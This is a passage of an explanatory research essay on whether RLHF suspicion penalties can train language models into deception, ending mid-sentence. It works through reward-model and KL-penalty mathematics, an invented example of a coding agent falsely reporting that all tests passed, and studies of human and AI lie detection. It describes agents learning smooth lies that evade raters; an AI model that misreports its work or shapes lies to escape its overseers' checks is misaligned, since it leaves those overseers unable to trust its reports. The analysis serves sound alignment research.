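# Whether a suspicious reward signal can instill the deception it suspects

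## How a rater's suspicion turns into a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly by using ratings. The model produces answers, a rater scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the ratings express human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers tried it early on in simulated control problems and Atari games, then on summarising and following instructions, and ChatGPT made it famous. The rater can be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers.

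Raters sometimes mark an answer down because it looks like a lie. A suspicion penalty is the resulting reduction in reward, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Deception here means output that conveys something false when the model has the information to know it is false. For example, a coding agent deceives its user if it says that every test passed when its own log records a skipped test.

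A suspicion penalty is meant to train deception away. But raters react to how an answer looks, so the penalty might favour lies that look honest, answers that commit to very little, or a show of candour. It might also give the model the character its raters feared. Or raters' suspicions might be so inconsistent that they average out. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how a rating changes a model.

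### From one rating to a changed model

Suppose a rater compares two replies from a coding agent that was asked whether all tests passed. The rater thinks one reply is evasive and so picks the other. The developer stores the prompt, both replies and the choice, but usually not the reason for it.

Many thousands of such choices go into a reward model, a model that predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer y a score r(y) and makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their scores:

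P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If raters pick the innocent-looking reply three times out of four, the two replies' scores must differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to fit those choices. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that comparisons can identify only those features of the reward that change score differences. If a rater distrusts every answer equally, the distrust cancels within each pair and does not affect the reward. But suppose that in the collected pairs the false replies are always the nervous-sounding ones. Nervousness is then a surface cue, a feature of wording or manner that makes raters suspicious and is separate from whether the answer is true. A reward for truth and a reward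 for composure would fit those pairs equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Raters' tastes do pass into reward models in practice, though the best-documented case concerns flattery rather than suspicion. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win comparisons in existing human preference data. Human raters and reward models both sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimising against those reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

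Some developers skip the comparisons and have an AI judge score answers directly, often against a rubric. Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing such rubrics in which each "pitfall" item carries a weight of −1 or −2. A pitfall item for evasiveness would be a written suspicion penalty. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but more bias. For suspicion, the bias matters more than the noise, because a judge biased against some phrasing penalizes it in every batch.

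During training, the model writes new answers to prompts, and the reward model or judge scores them. Reinforcement learning calls the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters by a small step. Lambert writes this step as the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. The step makes the answer more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In common versions, the number is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so an answer benefits from seeming less suspect than the others.

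Several of these algorithms also apply one number to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in the answer. If a shifty phrase lowers an answer's reward, the update makes that phrase less likely, along with the false claim next to it and the good sentence before it. Over many samples, training separates the effects of these parts to the extent that the samples vary. If the policy often produces the same false claim without the shifty phrase, and those answers score well, it learns to drop the phrase while still making the claim.

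This process does not normally put the rater or the suspicion into the model's input. It only makes some of the model's answers more likely and others less likely. Some other training methods do put objections into words, which a suspicion penalty alone does not. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the model criticises its own answers against written principles, one of which can be truthfulness, and training then uses the revised answers. Lambert also describes how the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model partly by having a judge insert hints about common bugs into the text of the model's attempts.

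Training on the reward model's score alone may drive the policy towards answers that score well but are useless. Most RLHF implementations therefore add a final component, a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution of answers moves away from the starting model's. (KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.) A large KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The inverse of the penalty's weight is the optimisation pressure, λ, which expresses how strongly training favours high reward.

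### What the pressure does to a behaviour

Training of this kind looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the starting model

and the best possible policy has a simple form. Write P(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y to a given prompt, and P′(y) for its probability after training. Then

P′(y) = P(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is old. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for agents that act over many steps. The notation in this literature invites mistakes. Both of those papers write β for the weight on the KL penalty, so that their exponent is r/β, while others write β for the pressure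 itself. Lambert's λ is a penalty weight. Here λ always means pressure, so larger λ means harder training.

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(λ × their reward gap). With the gap of 1.1 from the comparison above, the odds in favour of the innocent-looking reply triple at λ = 1 and grow ninefold at λ = 2. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward.

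Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this into a statement about behaviour. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer is deceptive and 0 if it is not. Its average under the trained model is the starting model's average of g · exp(λr), divided by Z. Subtract the starting average of g, and the numerator that remains is the textbook definition of a covariance:

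change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z

Here the covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers, and Z is the average of exp(λr) over those answers. A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers with a large weight exp(λr). The rater's intentions are not part of the formula, so a penalty designed to reduce deception will increase it if deceptive answers have a higher average weight than the others.

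When g is a yes-or-no feature with starting frequency p, the same expression becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

with M₁ the average of exp(λr) among answers that have the feature and M₀ the average among those that lack it. The factor p(1 − p) vanishes when the model never shows the feature or always does, so in this idealised picture the reward can only redistribute what is there. A rater's suspicion cannot conjure up a lie to which the starting model gives no probability at all.

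Under weak pressure (small λ), exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the change is roughly λ times the covariance of g with the reward itself. Its sign depends on whether answers with the feature earn more on average than answers without it. If the reward is just a deduction for suspicion, this depends on the rater's true positive rate, which is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of honest answers it flags. Weak pressure reduces deception on a prompt exactly when the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate.

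Raters' win rates can be a misleading guide to average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward gap between two groups of answers equals the average log-odds of winning in comparisons between them. A few near-certain losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 95% of an agent's lies beat an honest answer with probability 0.6, and the remaining 5% are so glaring that they win once in ten thousand comparisons. The lies then win 57% of the time but earn slightly less reward on average than honest answers. Weak training on those ratings would reduce lying, even though the raters usually preferred the lie.

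The theorem compares a trained model with its starting point, but for a suspicion penalty it is more useful to compare with a model trained on the same reward without the penalty. The formula also covers this case. If the reward is quality q minus a suspicion penalty s, then exp(λ(q − s)) splits into exp(λq) times exp(−λs), so the policy trained on both is the quality-only policy reweighted by exp(−λs). The covariance rule therefore holds with the quality-only policy as the reference. The penalty's effect depends on which answers look suspicious among those that quality-only training would have produced, which may be more polished than the starting model's.

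All of this assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data, and an algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they tested the direction of the effect on real models, using sycophancy as the behaviour. They took factual questions that included a user's wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers per prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, agreement with the wrong belief rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

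That supports the sign rule well, though the evidence comes from selecting among answers, without changing any parameters. They also report that a model fully trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned counterpart. This fits the simple comparison of averages less well, because agreement earned less on most prompts. The size of the gaps or the strength of the training may explain the result.

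λ is often hard to estimate in practice. According to Lambert, many recent setups for training reasoning models switch off the KL penalty, which in theory makes the pressure infinite. Real runs stop after a finite number of steps, and he reports growing evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples resists large drift even without an explicit penalty. Still, the trend is towards stronger pressure, where comparing averages is no longer a reliable guide.

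### Four answers about a skipped test

Suppose an agent has skipped a test, its user asks whether all tests passed, and the agent can answer in four ways. It can plainly admit that it skipped one. It can give a guarded but honest answer, saying that the tests it ran passed and that the user should check the log before relying on full coverage. It can falsely claim that everything passed, but with noticeable signs of lying, such as too much reassurance or a detail that does not fit. Or it can make the same false claim without those signs.

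In this invented example, the rater flags the visibly shaky lie 80% of the time, and the smooth lie and the guarded honest answer 10% of the time each. The rater flags the plain admission 30% of the time, because a reader who learns of one skipped test may wonder what else was skipped. The reward is minus the chance of a flag. The shares in the table are calculated from these numbers with the formula above.

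| Answer | Chance of a flag | Start | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain admission | 0.3 | 40% | 39.6% | 37.4% | 26.6% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Guarded honest answer | 0.1 | 20% | 24.2% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 44.0% | 50% |
| False, with visible signs | 0.8 | 20% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| False, smooth | 0.1 | 20% | 24.2% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 44.0% | 50% |
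| All false answers | | 40% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 37.2% | 44.1% | 50% |

At the start, the rater's true positive rate is 45% and its false positive rate is just over 23%, so false answers receive less reward on average and weak pressure reduces them. Their share falls from 40% to a low of about 34.6% near λ = 2.4, then rises back to 40% by λ = 6.8. Beyond that, the suspicious rater has produced an agent that lies more often than it did before training.

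A single training step shows why. Suppose the policy samples each of the four answers once, and the algorithm scores each against the average of the others. The shaky lie gets −0.63, the guarded answer and the smooth lie get +0.3 each, and the plain admission gets +0.03. Once shaky lies have almost disappeared, a typical sample contains only the other three answers, and the admission gets −0.2 while the guarded answer and the smooth lie get +0.1 each. The rater still gives each answer the same reward. The admission's score falls because the penalty has removed nearly all the shaky lies, which had been lowering the average it was compared against.

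Under strong pressure, the outcome depends on small differences in how often the rater flags the answers it suspects least. If the rater flags the smooth lie 20% of the time instead of 10%, false answers fall to 22.5% at λ = 10 and 11.5% at λ = 20, and tend to zero as λ grows. If it flags the smooth lie 5% of the time, false answers reach 56.5% at λ = 10 and tend to 100%. The rater's true positive rates at flag rates of 20%, 10% and 5% are 50%, 45% and 42.5%, which someone auditing the rater might well consider similar. Average flag rates determine the outcome under weak pressure, but as pressure increases, the least suspected answer takes over. If that answer is a lie, a small starting share means only that it takes more pressure to become dominant.

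The reversal can also run in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which the undesirable answers earn a steady moderate reward, while most good answers earn nothing and a rare few earn a great deal. Weak pressure then favours the bad behaviour, but strong pressure favours the good. The equivalent for suspicion would be a form of honest answer that almost no rater distrusts. In the example, no honest answer beats the smooth lie, and the best one, the guarded answer, only ties with it. Plain admission, presumably the answer one would most like to encourage, loses more than two thirds of its share by λ = 10. Even in the variant where lying disappears in the limit, plain admission drops from 40% to 16.5% at λ = 10 and also tends to zero.

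### Three meanings of "instilling" the trait

Whether suspicion instills deception depends on what "instill" means. It could mean that the model deceives more often than it would have without the penalty. In the example, this happens at λ = 10 but not at λ = 2.

Another meaning is concealment, where the model deceives about as often as before but the deception is harder to spot. This already happens at λ = 2. False answers have dropped from 40% to 34.8%, but smooth lies have risen from 20% of all answers to 27.9%, and the chance that a given lie is flagged has fallen from 45% to about 24%. The rater's own flags would be a badly misleading measure of progress. Correct flags fall from 18% of all answers at the start to 8.3% at λ = 2 and 4.4% at λ = 10, even though the true rate of lying has risen by λ = 10. To tell less deception from better-hidden deception, an experiment needs a way to check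 the truth that doesn't depend on the rater. For the skipped test, that could be the agent's log.

The remaining meaning is a disposition, where the penalty makes the model deceive or conceal in situations its training never included. An agent trained on questions about tests might start to slant its account of a budget or a medical record. People who say that suspicion could "make a model deceptive" often mean this.

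The formula describes the distribution of answers that training arrives at on the prompts it covers, but not the network's dispositions. Shapira and colleagues solve for the best distribution on each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can affect its answers to others. Two networks could give the four answers in the same proportions when asked about tests, and earn the same reward on the training prompts, for different reasons. Training might have taught one a smooth way of reporting test results, and strengthened a more general tendency to cover up faults in the other.

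Some effects of this training are likely to spread to other domains, since Lambert writes that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than fine-tuning on example answers does. The model could therefore develop a general disposition, but it's unclear which one. A model rewarded for unsuspicious answers might carry over a calm tone without becoming any less honest elsewhere. Tests on prompts outside the training set are needed to determine whether a model infers a deceptive character from its guarded answers and adopts it.

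## What people and AI judges react to when they suspect a lie

In the skipped-test example, the invented rater flagged shaky lies eight times as often as smooth ones, and that ratio caused most of what went wrong. Real raters might behave quite differently. Psychologists have tested how people judge lies since the 1940s, mostly with recorded speech. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models.

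A suspicion score mixes several things, so it helps to write it as a sum. For one rater and one answer y,

suspicion of y = a + c(y) + f · D(y) + e

Here a is the rater's general level of distrust, which is the same for every answer. c(y) is raters' shared reaction to surface cues, such as unease at a nervous tone. D(y) is 1 if the answer is deceptive and 0 if it isn't, so f is the extra suspicion an answer gets because it is deceptive. Finally, e is random error, which would be different if the same rater read the same answer on another day.

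Only c and f can push suspicion in a consistent direction, because a cancels in comparisons and e has no consistent direction. A suspicion penalty works roughly as intended if f dominates, but it mostly trains the model's manner if c does.

The split is less clean than it looks in the formula. Raters can't see falsehood directly, so unless they have outside evidence, such as the agent's log, they can learn about D only from the answer itself. It's best to think of f as the difference that remains when two answers look alike and only one of them is true. If one rater in a thousand dislikes exclamation marks, that dislike behaves like random error in the pooled ratings, but if the same rater scores every answer, as an AI judge usually does, it behaves like a surface cue.

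### How often people are right

The standard estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, about 40 participants each watched or heard 16 short messages from strangers and decided whether each was a lie. They had no special training and no aids such as a polygraph. Participants were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since most experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths.

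That average combines two rates. Participants correctly called 61.3% of true messages true but caught only 47.6% of the lies. In the terms used for the skipped test, their true positive rate was 47.6% and their false positive rate was 38.7%. The gap of about nine points is small, but it is positive, and weak training pressure can reduce deception only if it is.

Suppose a policy starts out lying 40% of the time and its reward is minus the chance of a flag. If participants like these flag every lie at the average rate for lies and every honest answer at the average rate for truths, the share of lies falls only to 37.9% at λ = 1. But average accuracy doesn't measure how suspicious the smoothest lies look, which matters more under strong pressure.

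The equal mix of lies and truths also makes the participants' flags look more accurate than they would if lies were rare. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, discusses the implications of these very common fifty-fifty designs. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive and raters flag lies and truths at the same rates as before. They would then flag about 48 lies and 348 honest answers, so roughly seven of every eight penalties would fall on honest ones. People might be less suspicious when lies are rare, which would lower both rates, but most flags would still be false alarms.

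Groups of people differ less in how accurately they tell lies from truths than in how readily they suspect a lie. After removing the variation that comes from small samples, Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 8.1 points for the share of messages that participants believed. In studies where participants caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Most of the difference between groups that caught many lies and groups that caught few was therefore in how readily they said "lie".

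The pattern is similar among individuals. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a second meta-analysis by the same two researchers, found that people differ less in their ability to detect lies than in their inclination to believe others. Whether a listener believed a statement depended more on how credible the speaker seemed than on any other individual difference. In the 2006 data, people whose jobs involve judging credibility did no better than anyone else, so hiring more experienced raters would probably not improve f much.

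### Which cues people follow

If people recognise lies only slightly better than chance, their suspicions could be mostly random. To find out whether those suspicions follow a consistent pattern, researchers need to look at what the statements people suspect have in common.

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues to examine how liars behave differently from truth-tellers. On average, liars were less forthcoming, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, so a smooth account should not be taken as a sign of honesty. Many of the behaviours had only a weak link with lying or no visible link. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses computer simulations to argue that publication bias and small studies may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

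Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, gathered 153 samples of speakers, 4,638 people in all, and measured how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with seeming deceptive. They compared those correlations with the ones for actual deception, recalculated from the earlier cue data. In the selection below, a positive number means that more of the cue goes with more perceived or actual lying.

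| Cue | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Tells a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Has a pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Is cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Pauses silently | 0.27 | 0.01 |
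| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

People distrust speakers who seem incompetent, unsure or inconsistent, and they believe speakers who are fluent, pleasant and detailed. Competence is the starkest case, though the near-zero figure for its link to actual lying rests on only three studies with 90 speakers in total. If raters react the same way to coding agents' reports, they would suspect a clumsy honest report more than a polished false one.

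Hartwig and Bond argue, with good evidence, that the cues people associate with lying broadly match the cues that accompany it. Across the 57 cues for which they had both kinds of data, the correlation between a cue's link to perceived lying and its link to actual lying was 0.59. It rose to 0.72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both on the same speakers. They found no case where people took a reliable sign of truth for a sign of lying, or the reverse. The main discrepancy was that cues were, on average, 2.77 times as strongly linked to perceived lying as to actual lying. After Hartwig and Bond divided the perceived links by that factor, a significant difference remained for only one cue, arm movements.

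When someone must decide on weak evidence, their judgments will be more closely related to that evidence than the truth is. This would happen even if they used the evidence perfectly, so the larger size isn't a mistake in itself.

Hartwig and Bond made this precise with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which a judge sees the truth only through imperfect cues. It breaks accuracy, meaning the correlation between suspicion and actual lying, into parts:

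accuracy = R_D · R_P · G + C · √(1 − R_D²) · √(1 − R_P²)

R_D is how well the measured cues predict lying, and R_P is how well the same cues predict suspicion. G is the correlation between those two predictions, so it is high when people weigh the cues in the way that would best reveal lies. C is the correlation between the parts of lying and suspicion that the cues don't explain. It reflects any ability to detect lies from something the researchers didn't measure.

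The meta-analysis gave 0.36 for R_D, 0.63 for R_P and 0.21 for accuracy. No study had reported C, so Hartwig and Bond first set it to zero, solved for G and got 0.93. If C is zero, people weigh the cues almost ideally and fail because the cues are poor. Hartwig and Bond then tried values of C between 0.02 and 0.06, the range an earlier meta-analysis had found for other kinds of human judgment. These values lower G to between 0.73 and 0.86.

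The same calculation gives a rough size for f. With C in that range, the second half of the formula contributes between 0.014 and 0.043 of the total accuracy of 0.21. So perhaps 7 to 21% of people's modest ability to detect lies comes from something other than the measured cues, and some of that may come from cues nobody measured. These numbers could be well off, because the range for C comes from other tasks. Still, they suggest that people without outside evidence react to falsehood almost entirely through how a statement looks and sounds.

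The validity of people's cues is less reassuring for training, because a cue stays valid only while liars don't control it. Suppose raters correctly believe that liars give fewer details. That belief helps a little with ordinary speakers. But a policy under a suspicion penalty can learn to add details to a false claim, and raters who rely on the belief will then reward the lie.

### What people think they react to

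When asked how they spot a liar, most people give an answer that doesn't match their behaviour. Hartwig and Bond describe a survey of 58 countries in which averted gaze was the most common answer in 51. Levine (2018) notes that such beliefs are shared across cultures, religions and languages. But eye contact was more weakly linked to actual suspicion than most of the cues Hartwig and Bond examined. The cues most strongly linked to suspicion were incompetence and ambivalence, which people seldom mention.

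A developer therefore can't find out what a group of raters penalises just by asking them. Rubrics for AI judges have the same problem. If an expert lists the signs of evasion that seem obvious, the list may differ both from what liars do and from what the expert would react to when reading real answers, but an AI judge using the rubric would still penalise those signs consistently.

People react partly to traits that have no bearing on whether a particular statement is true, such as the shape of the speaker's face. In 14 samples, speakers with babyish faces seemed more honest; the correlation between having such a face and seeming deceptive was −0.37. Bond and DePaulo also found that participants believed 57.2% of messages from speakers with no special reason to succeed, but 53.4% from speakers who had one. Their explanation is that anyone who is afraid of being disbelieved, honest or not,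 starts to resemble the stereotype of a tormented liar.

Levine and colleagues tested the effect of a speaker's manner more directly in *Sender Demeanor* (2011). They chose speakers whose believability either matched or contradicted their honesty. When honest speakers looked honest and liars looked shifty, participants seemed good at detecting lies. With the pairing reversed, they did very badly, even though their skill was the same and only the speakers had changed.

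Training with a suspicion penalty also changes the mix of answers that raters see. In the skipped-test example, the rater caught a smaller share of the lies after training, even though it judged each kind of answer exactly as before.

### Suspicion of a text's author

Most of this evidence comes from faces and voices. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023) offers a comparison in writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked people whether a human or a language model had written short self-descriptions, like those in dating or job profiles. People couldn't reliably tell, but they tended to associate first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human authors. These associations were predictable enough that a model could exploit them to produce text that readers found more human than text written by humans.

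The cues that make readers suspect a machine wrote something may not be the ones that make them suspect a lie. But the experiment shows that readers can largely agree about what looks suspect even when their accuracy is near chance. Their errors followed a shared pattern that an optimiser could find, although near-chance accuracy is often taken as a sign that ratings are mostly noise.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and a language model changed written statements when asked to reverse a deception classifier's verdict. People made targeted use of deception cues, whereas the model made generic changes that signal truth.

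### Where AI judges lean

An AI judge's general level of distrust can also be far from a person's. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), Markowitz and Hancock found that the chatbots they tested were even more inclined than people to accept statements as true. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine found that their AI judges leaned heavily towards "lie" when the statements came from interrogations, but towards "truth" when people were talking about their friends.

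So AI judges are not trusting or suspicious in general, and their leaning probably changes with each new model. The worry for developers is that the framing of the task might set the level of distrust. A prompt that describes an answer as part of an investigation could make a judge more suspicious before it has read the answer.

A uniform leaning cancels if the judge gives graded scores, but not fully if the judge only says "lie" or "truth". Bond and DePaulo put the average distance between people's impressions of lies and truths at 0.24 standard deviations. In the usual model with two bell curves of equal width, a judge with that much skill and a threshold midway between the curves will flag lies about 9.5 percentage points more often than truths. If the same judge is so distrustful that it flags 90% of the truths, the gap shrinks to about 3.6 points. Its underlying ability to tell lies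 from truths is unchanged, but the reward reflects much less of it.

AI judges react to information outside the answer, too. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had several models rate their agreement with the same texts while varying the stated author. The models gave similar ratings when no author was given. Naming an author changed the ratings, and naming a Chinese author lowered them across models, including one developed in China. The study measured agreement rather than suspicion of deceit, but its design is relevant to both. The texts stayed the same, so neither their truth nor their style could explain the change in ratings.

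This kind of reaction doesn't bias a comparison if every candidate answer has the same label. But if the policy can affect the label, for example by citing a source that the judge tends to trust, the label becomes a surface cue. The policy might then learn to name such sources whether or not they support its claim.

### Why more ratings don't remove a judge's bias

A developer who distrusts a single rating might ask the same AI judge to score each answer many times and take the average. This is cheap, and it does reduce random error. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the average of n ratings has an error variance of σ²/n. But the other terms of the sum are the same every time:

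average suspicion = a + c(y) + f · D(y) + (average of n errors)

As n grows, the average settles on a + c(y) + f · D(y), which still contains the judge's whole reaction to surface cues.

Averaging a judge's ratings sometimes makes the outcome worse. Suppose falsehood adds 0.1 to the judge's suspicion, a nervous tone adds 0.3, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.4. A nervous honest answer then gets 0.2 more suspicion on average than a smooth lie. With one rating of each answer, the judge prefers the lie about 64% of the time and chooses the honest answer otherwise only because of random error. Averaging reduces that error, so the judge prefers the lie about 96% of the time with 25 ratings of each answer and almost always with 100.

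This is also why agreement between repeated ratings is weak evidence of their quality. A judge that gives the same score every time may have no random error but still be heavily biased.

Using several different judges is a better idea, since their private tastes can offset each other. How far it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let each judge's bias on a given answer vary around zero with the same variance, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' biases. Averaging m judges leaves a fraction

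ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

of the original bias variance. If ρ is zero, five judges cut it to 20%. If ρ is 0.5, five judges cut it only to 60%, and no number of judges can get it below 50%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) gives reason to expect a high ρ. The study compared many models' answers to the same questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. The tasks weren't lie detection, and models might disagree more about what looks evasive than about a multiple-choice question. But a panel of the strongest available models is probably less independent than one would expect from models made by different companies.

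Groups of human judges have a similar problem. In the median study that Hartwig and Bond collected, 88 people judged the same 16 speakers. Averaging over that many people removes most of the effect of any one person's mood or inattention, but the reactions to competence and uncertainty remained because the participants shared them.

### How large each part is, and what changes in text

People react strongly to shared surface cues. Measured cues correlate with suspicion at 0.63, so they account for about 40% of the variation in how deceptive speakers seem. Suspicion correlates with actual lying at only 0.21, so the two share about 4% of their variation, and the cues also account for most of that overlap. The 40% is probably too high for a single judgment by one rater, since many of the studies averaged over participants. It could also be too low for the average reader, because researchers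 can only include cues they thought to measure.

General distrust is also large, at least in the sense that it varies more than skill between groups of people and, for AI judges, varies widely between settings. The reaction to falsehood beyond its visible signs, f, is small when the rater has nothing to check an answer against. But f could be the largest term for a rater who can open the agent's log, unlike someone watching a stranger on video. Random error is harder to estimate from these studies because many of them average it out before reporting results. It certainly doesn't account for all suspicion, which it would have to do for the sceptical view to hold.

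Some of the human evidence can't apply to a model's written answers, because text has no face, gaze or fidgeting hands. Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers seemed less honest on video, but their motivation made no difference when participants could only hear them, which suggests this effect depends on being seen. Detail, plausibility, consistency and expressed uncertainty are present in writing as well as speech, and they are among the stronger cues in the table.

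Taking away the picture doesn't seem to hurt people's accuracy, either. Participants who saw silent video did worst, at 50.5%, while those who heard speech, with or without the picture, scored between 53% and 54%. In experiments that compared media directly, people reading transcripts told lies from truths better than people watching silent video, and not significantly worse than people who could hear the speaker. People believed transcripts less often than full recordings, though only five comparisons support this. So moving from speech to text might raise a without changing f much.

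The close match between the cues people use to detect lies and the cues liars give is the result least likely to carry over to the training of a policy. It comes from speakers who told a few stories to strangers and got no feedback on which ones aroused suspicion, whereas a policy gets that feedback on every answer it is trained on.

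## When suspicion is random: training on noisy rewards

A sceptic can accept that people are poor lie detectors and still expect their suspicion to do little harm. One rater distrusts short answers, another distrusts long ones, and a third is tired by late afternoon. When a developer pools thousands of ratings, the penalties for any particular style might cancel out, so the model would learn nothing about how to look innocent. Part of this argument is a mathematical fact.

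### What cancels

Distrust that lowers every answer's score equally cancels within each comparison, as noted earlier. It also cancels when training scores each answer against the average for its prompt, because that average falls by the same amount, but only if the same rater scores all the answers to that prompt. If a suspicious rater scores some of them and a trusting rater scores the rest, the difference between the raters stays in the rewards. That difference acts as random error if the developer assigns answers to raters at random. But if the suspicious rater gets all the long answers, training will penalise length.

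Random error cancels for a different reason. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y, and ∇ for the rate of change as the model's parameters vary. A training step moves the parameters along r(y) · ∇log π(y). Suppose the reward includes an error e that has average μ and is independent of the answer. Its expected contribution to the step is

E[e · ∇log π(y)] = μ · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = μ · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

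The second equality holds because π∇log π equals ∇π, and the last because the probabilities add to one. A model can't make all its answers more likely at once, so updates from rewards that don't depend on the answer cancel on average.

Random errors in the reward don't cancel exactly in any single batch, and the remaining error moves the parameters in a direction unrelated to the answers' content. Over N answers, the sum of these random pushes grows in proportion to √N, while a consistent push grows in proportion to N. The harm from random error is therefore variance, which a developer can reduce with more samples.

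Raters might also get a verdict backwards. Suppose a rater who would normally flag an answer with probability p records the opposite verdict with probability ε. The chance of a recorded flag becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If raters give rewards of 0 or 1 and flip each verdict at random with probability ε, an answer whose average reward would have been p instead averages ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The added ε is the same for every answer, so the gap between any two answers is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 80% of the gap, and flipping 40% leaves 20%. The better answer still earns more on average as long as ε is below one half.

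When the two kinds of mistake have different rates, the factor becomes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the theory predicts that perfect learning is possible if the factor is positive and that training collapses if it is negative.

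Random flips shrink a rater's biases by the same factor as the rater's skill, so they don't make a biased rater any fairer. In the skipped-test example, flipping 40% of the verdicts at λ = 10 has the same effect as training at λ = 2 with no flips. This lowers the share of false answers from 44.1% to 34.8%. The noise reduces lying here only by weakening the training, and the developer could have got the same result by choosing a lower λ.

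The rule about signs holds when training uses the verdicts directly as rewards. It can fail when training instead uses a reward model fitted to the verdicts, because the Bradley-Terry model converts win rates into log-odds, and random flips shrink extreme log-odds much more than moderate ones. In the earlier example, most of an agent's lies narrowly beat an honest answer, but 5% are so glaring that they almost always lose. The average reward gap is −0.075, so weak training reduces lying. Suppose raters press the wrong button 1% of the time, and every comparison pits a lie against the same honest answer, so that the model can fit the win rates exactly. The narrow wins hardly change, but the glaring lies now win about once in a hundred comparisons instead of once in ten thousand. The average gap becomes +0.148, and weak training increases lying. The example is contrived, since lies and honest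 answers had almost equal average rewards to begin with, but it shows that noise unrelated to the answer can sometimes reverse the direction of training.

### A small shared tilt

A preference that raters share doesn't cancel, and it doesn't have to be large to matter. Suppose raters flag about one answer in five, which gives a single flag a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose they also flag one style 5 percentage points more often than another that is equally honest. With n ratings of each style, the standard error of the difference is

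0.4 × √(2/n)

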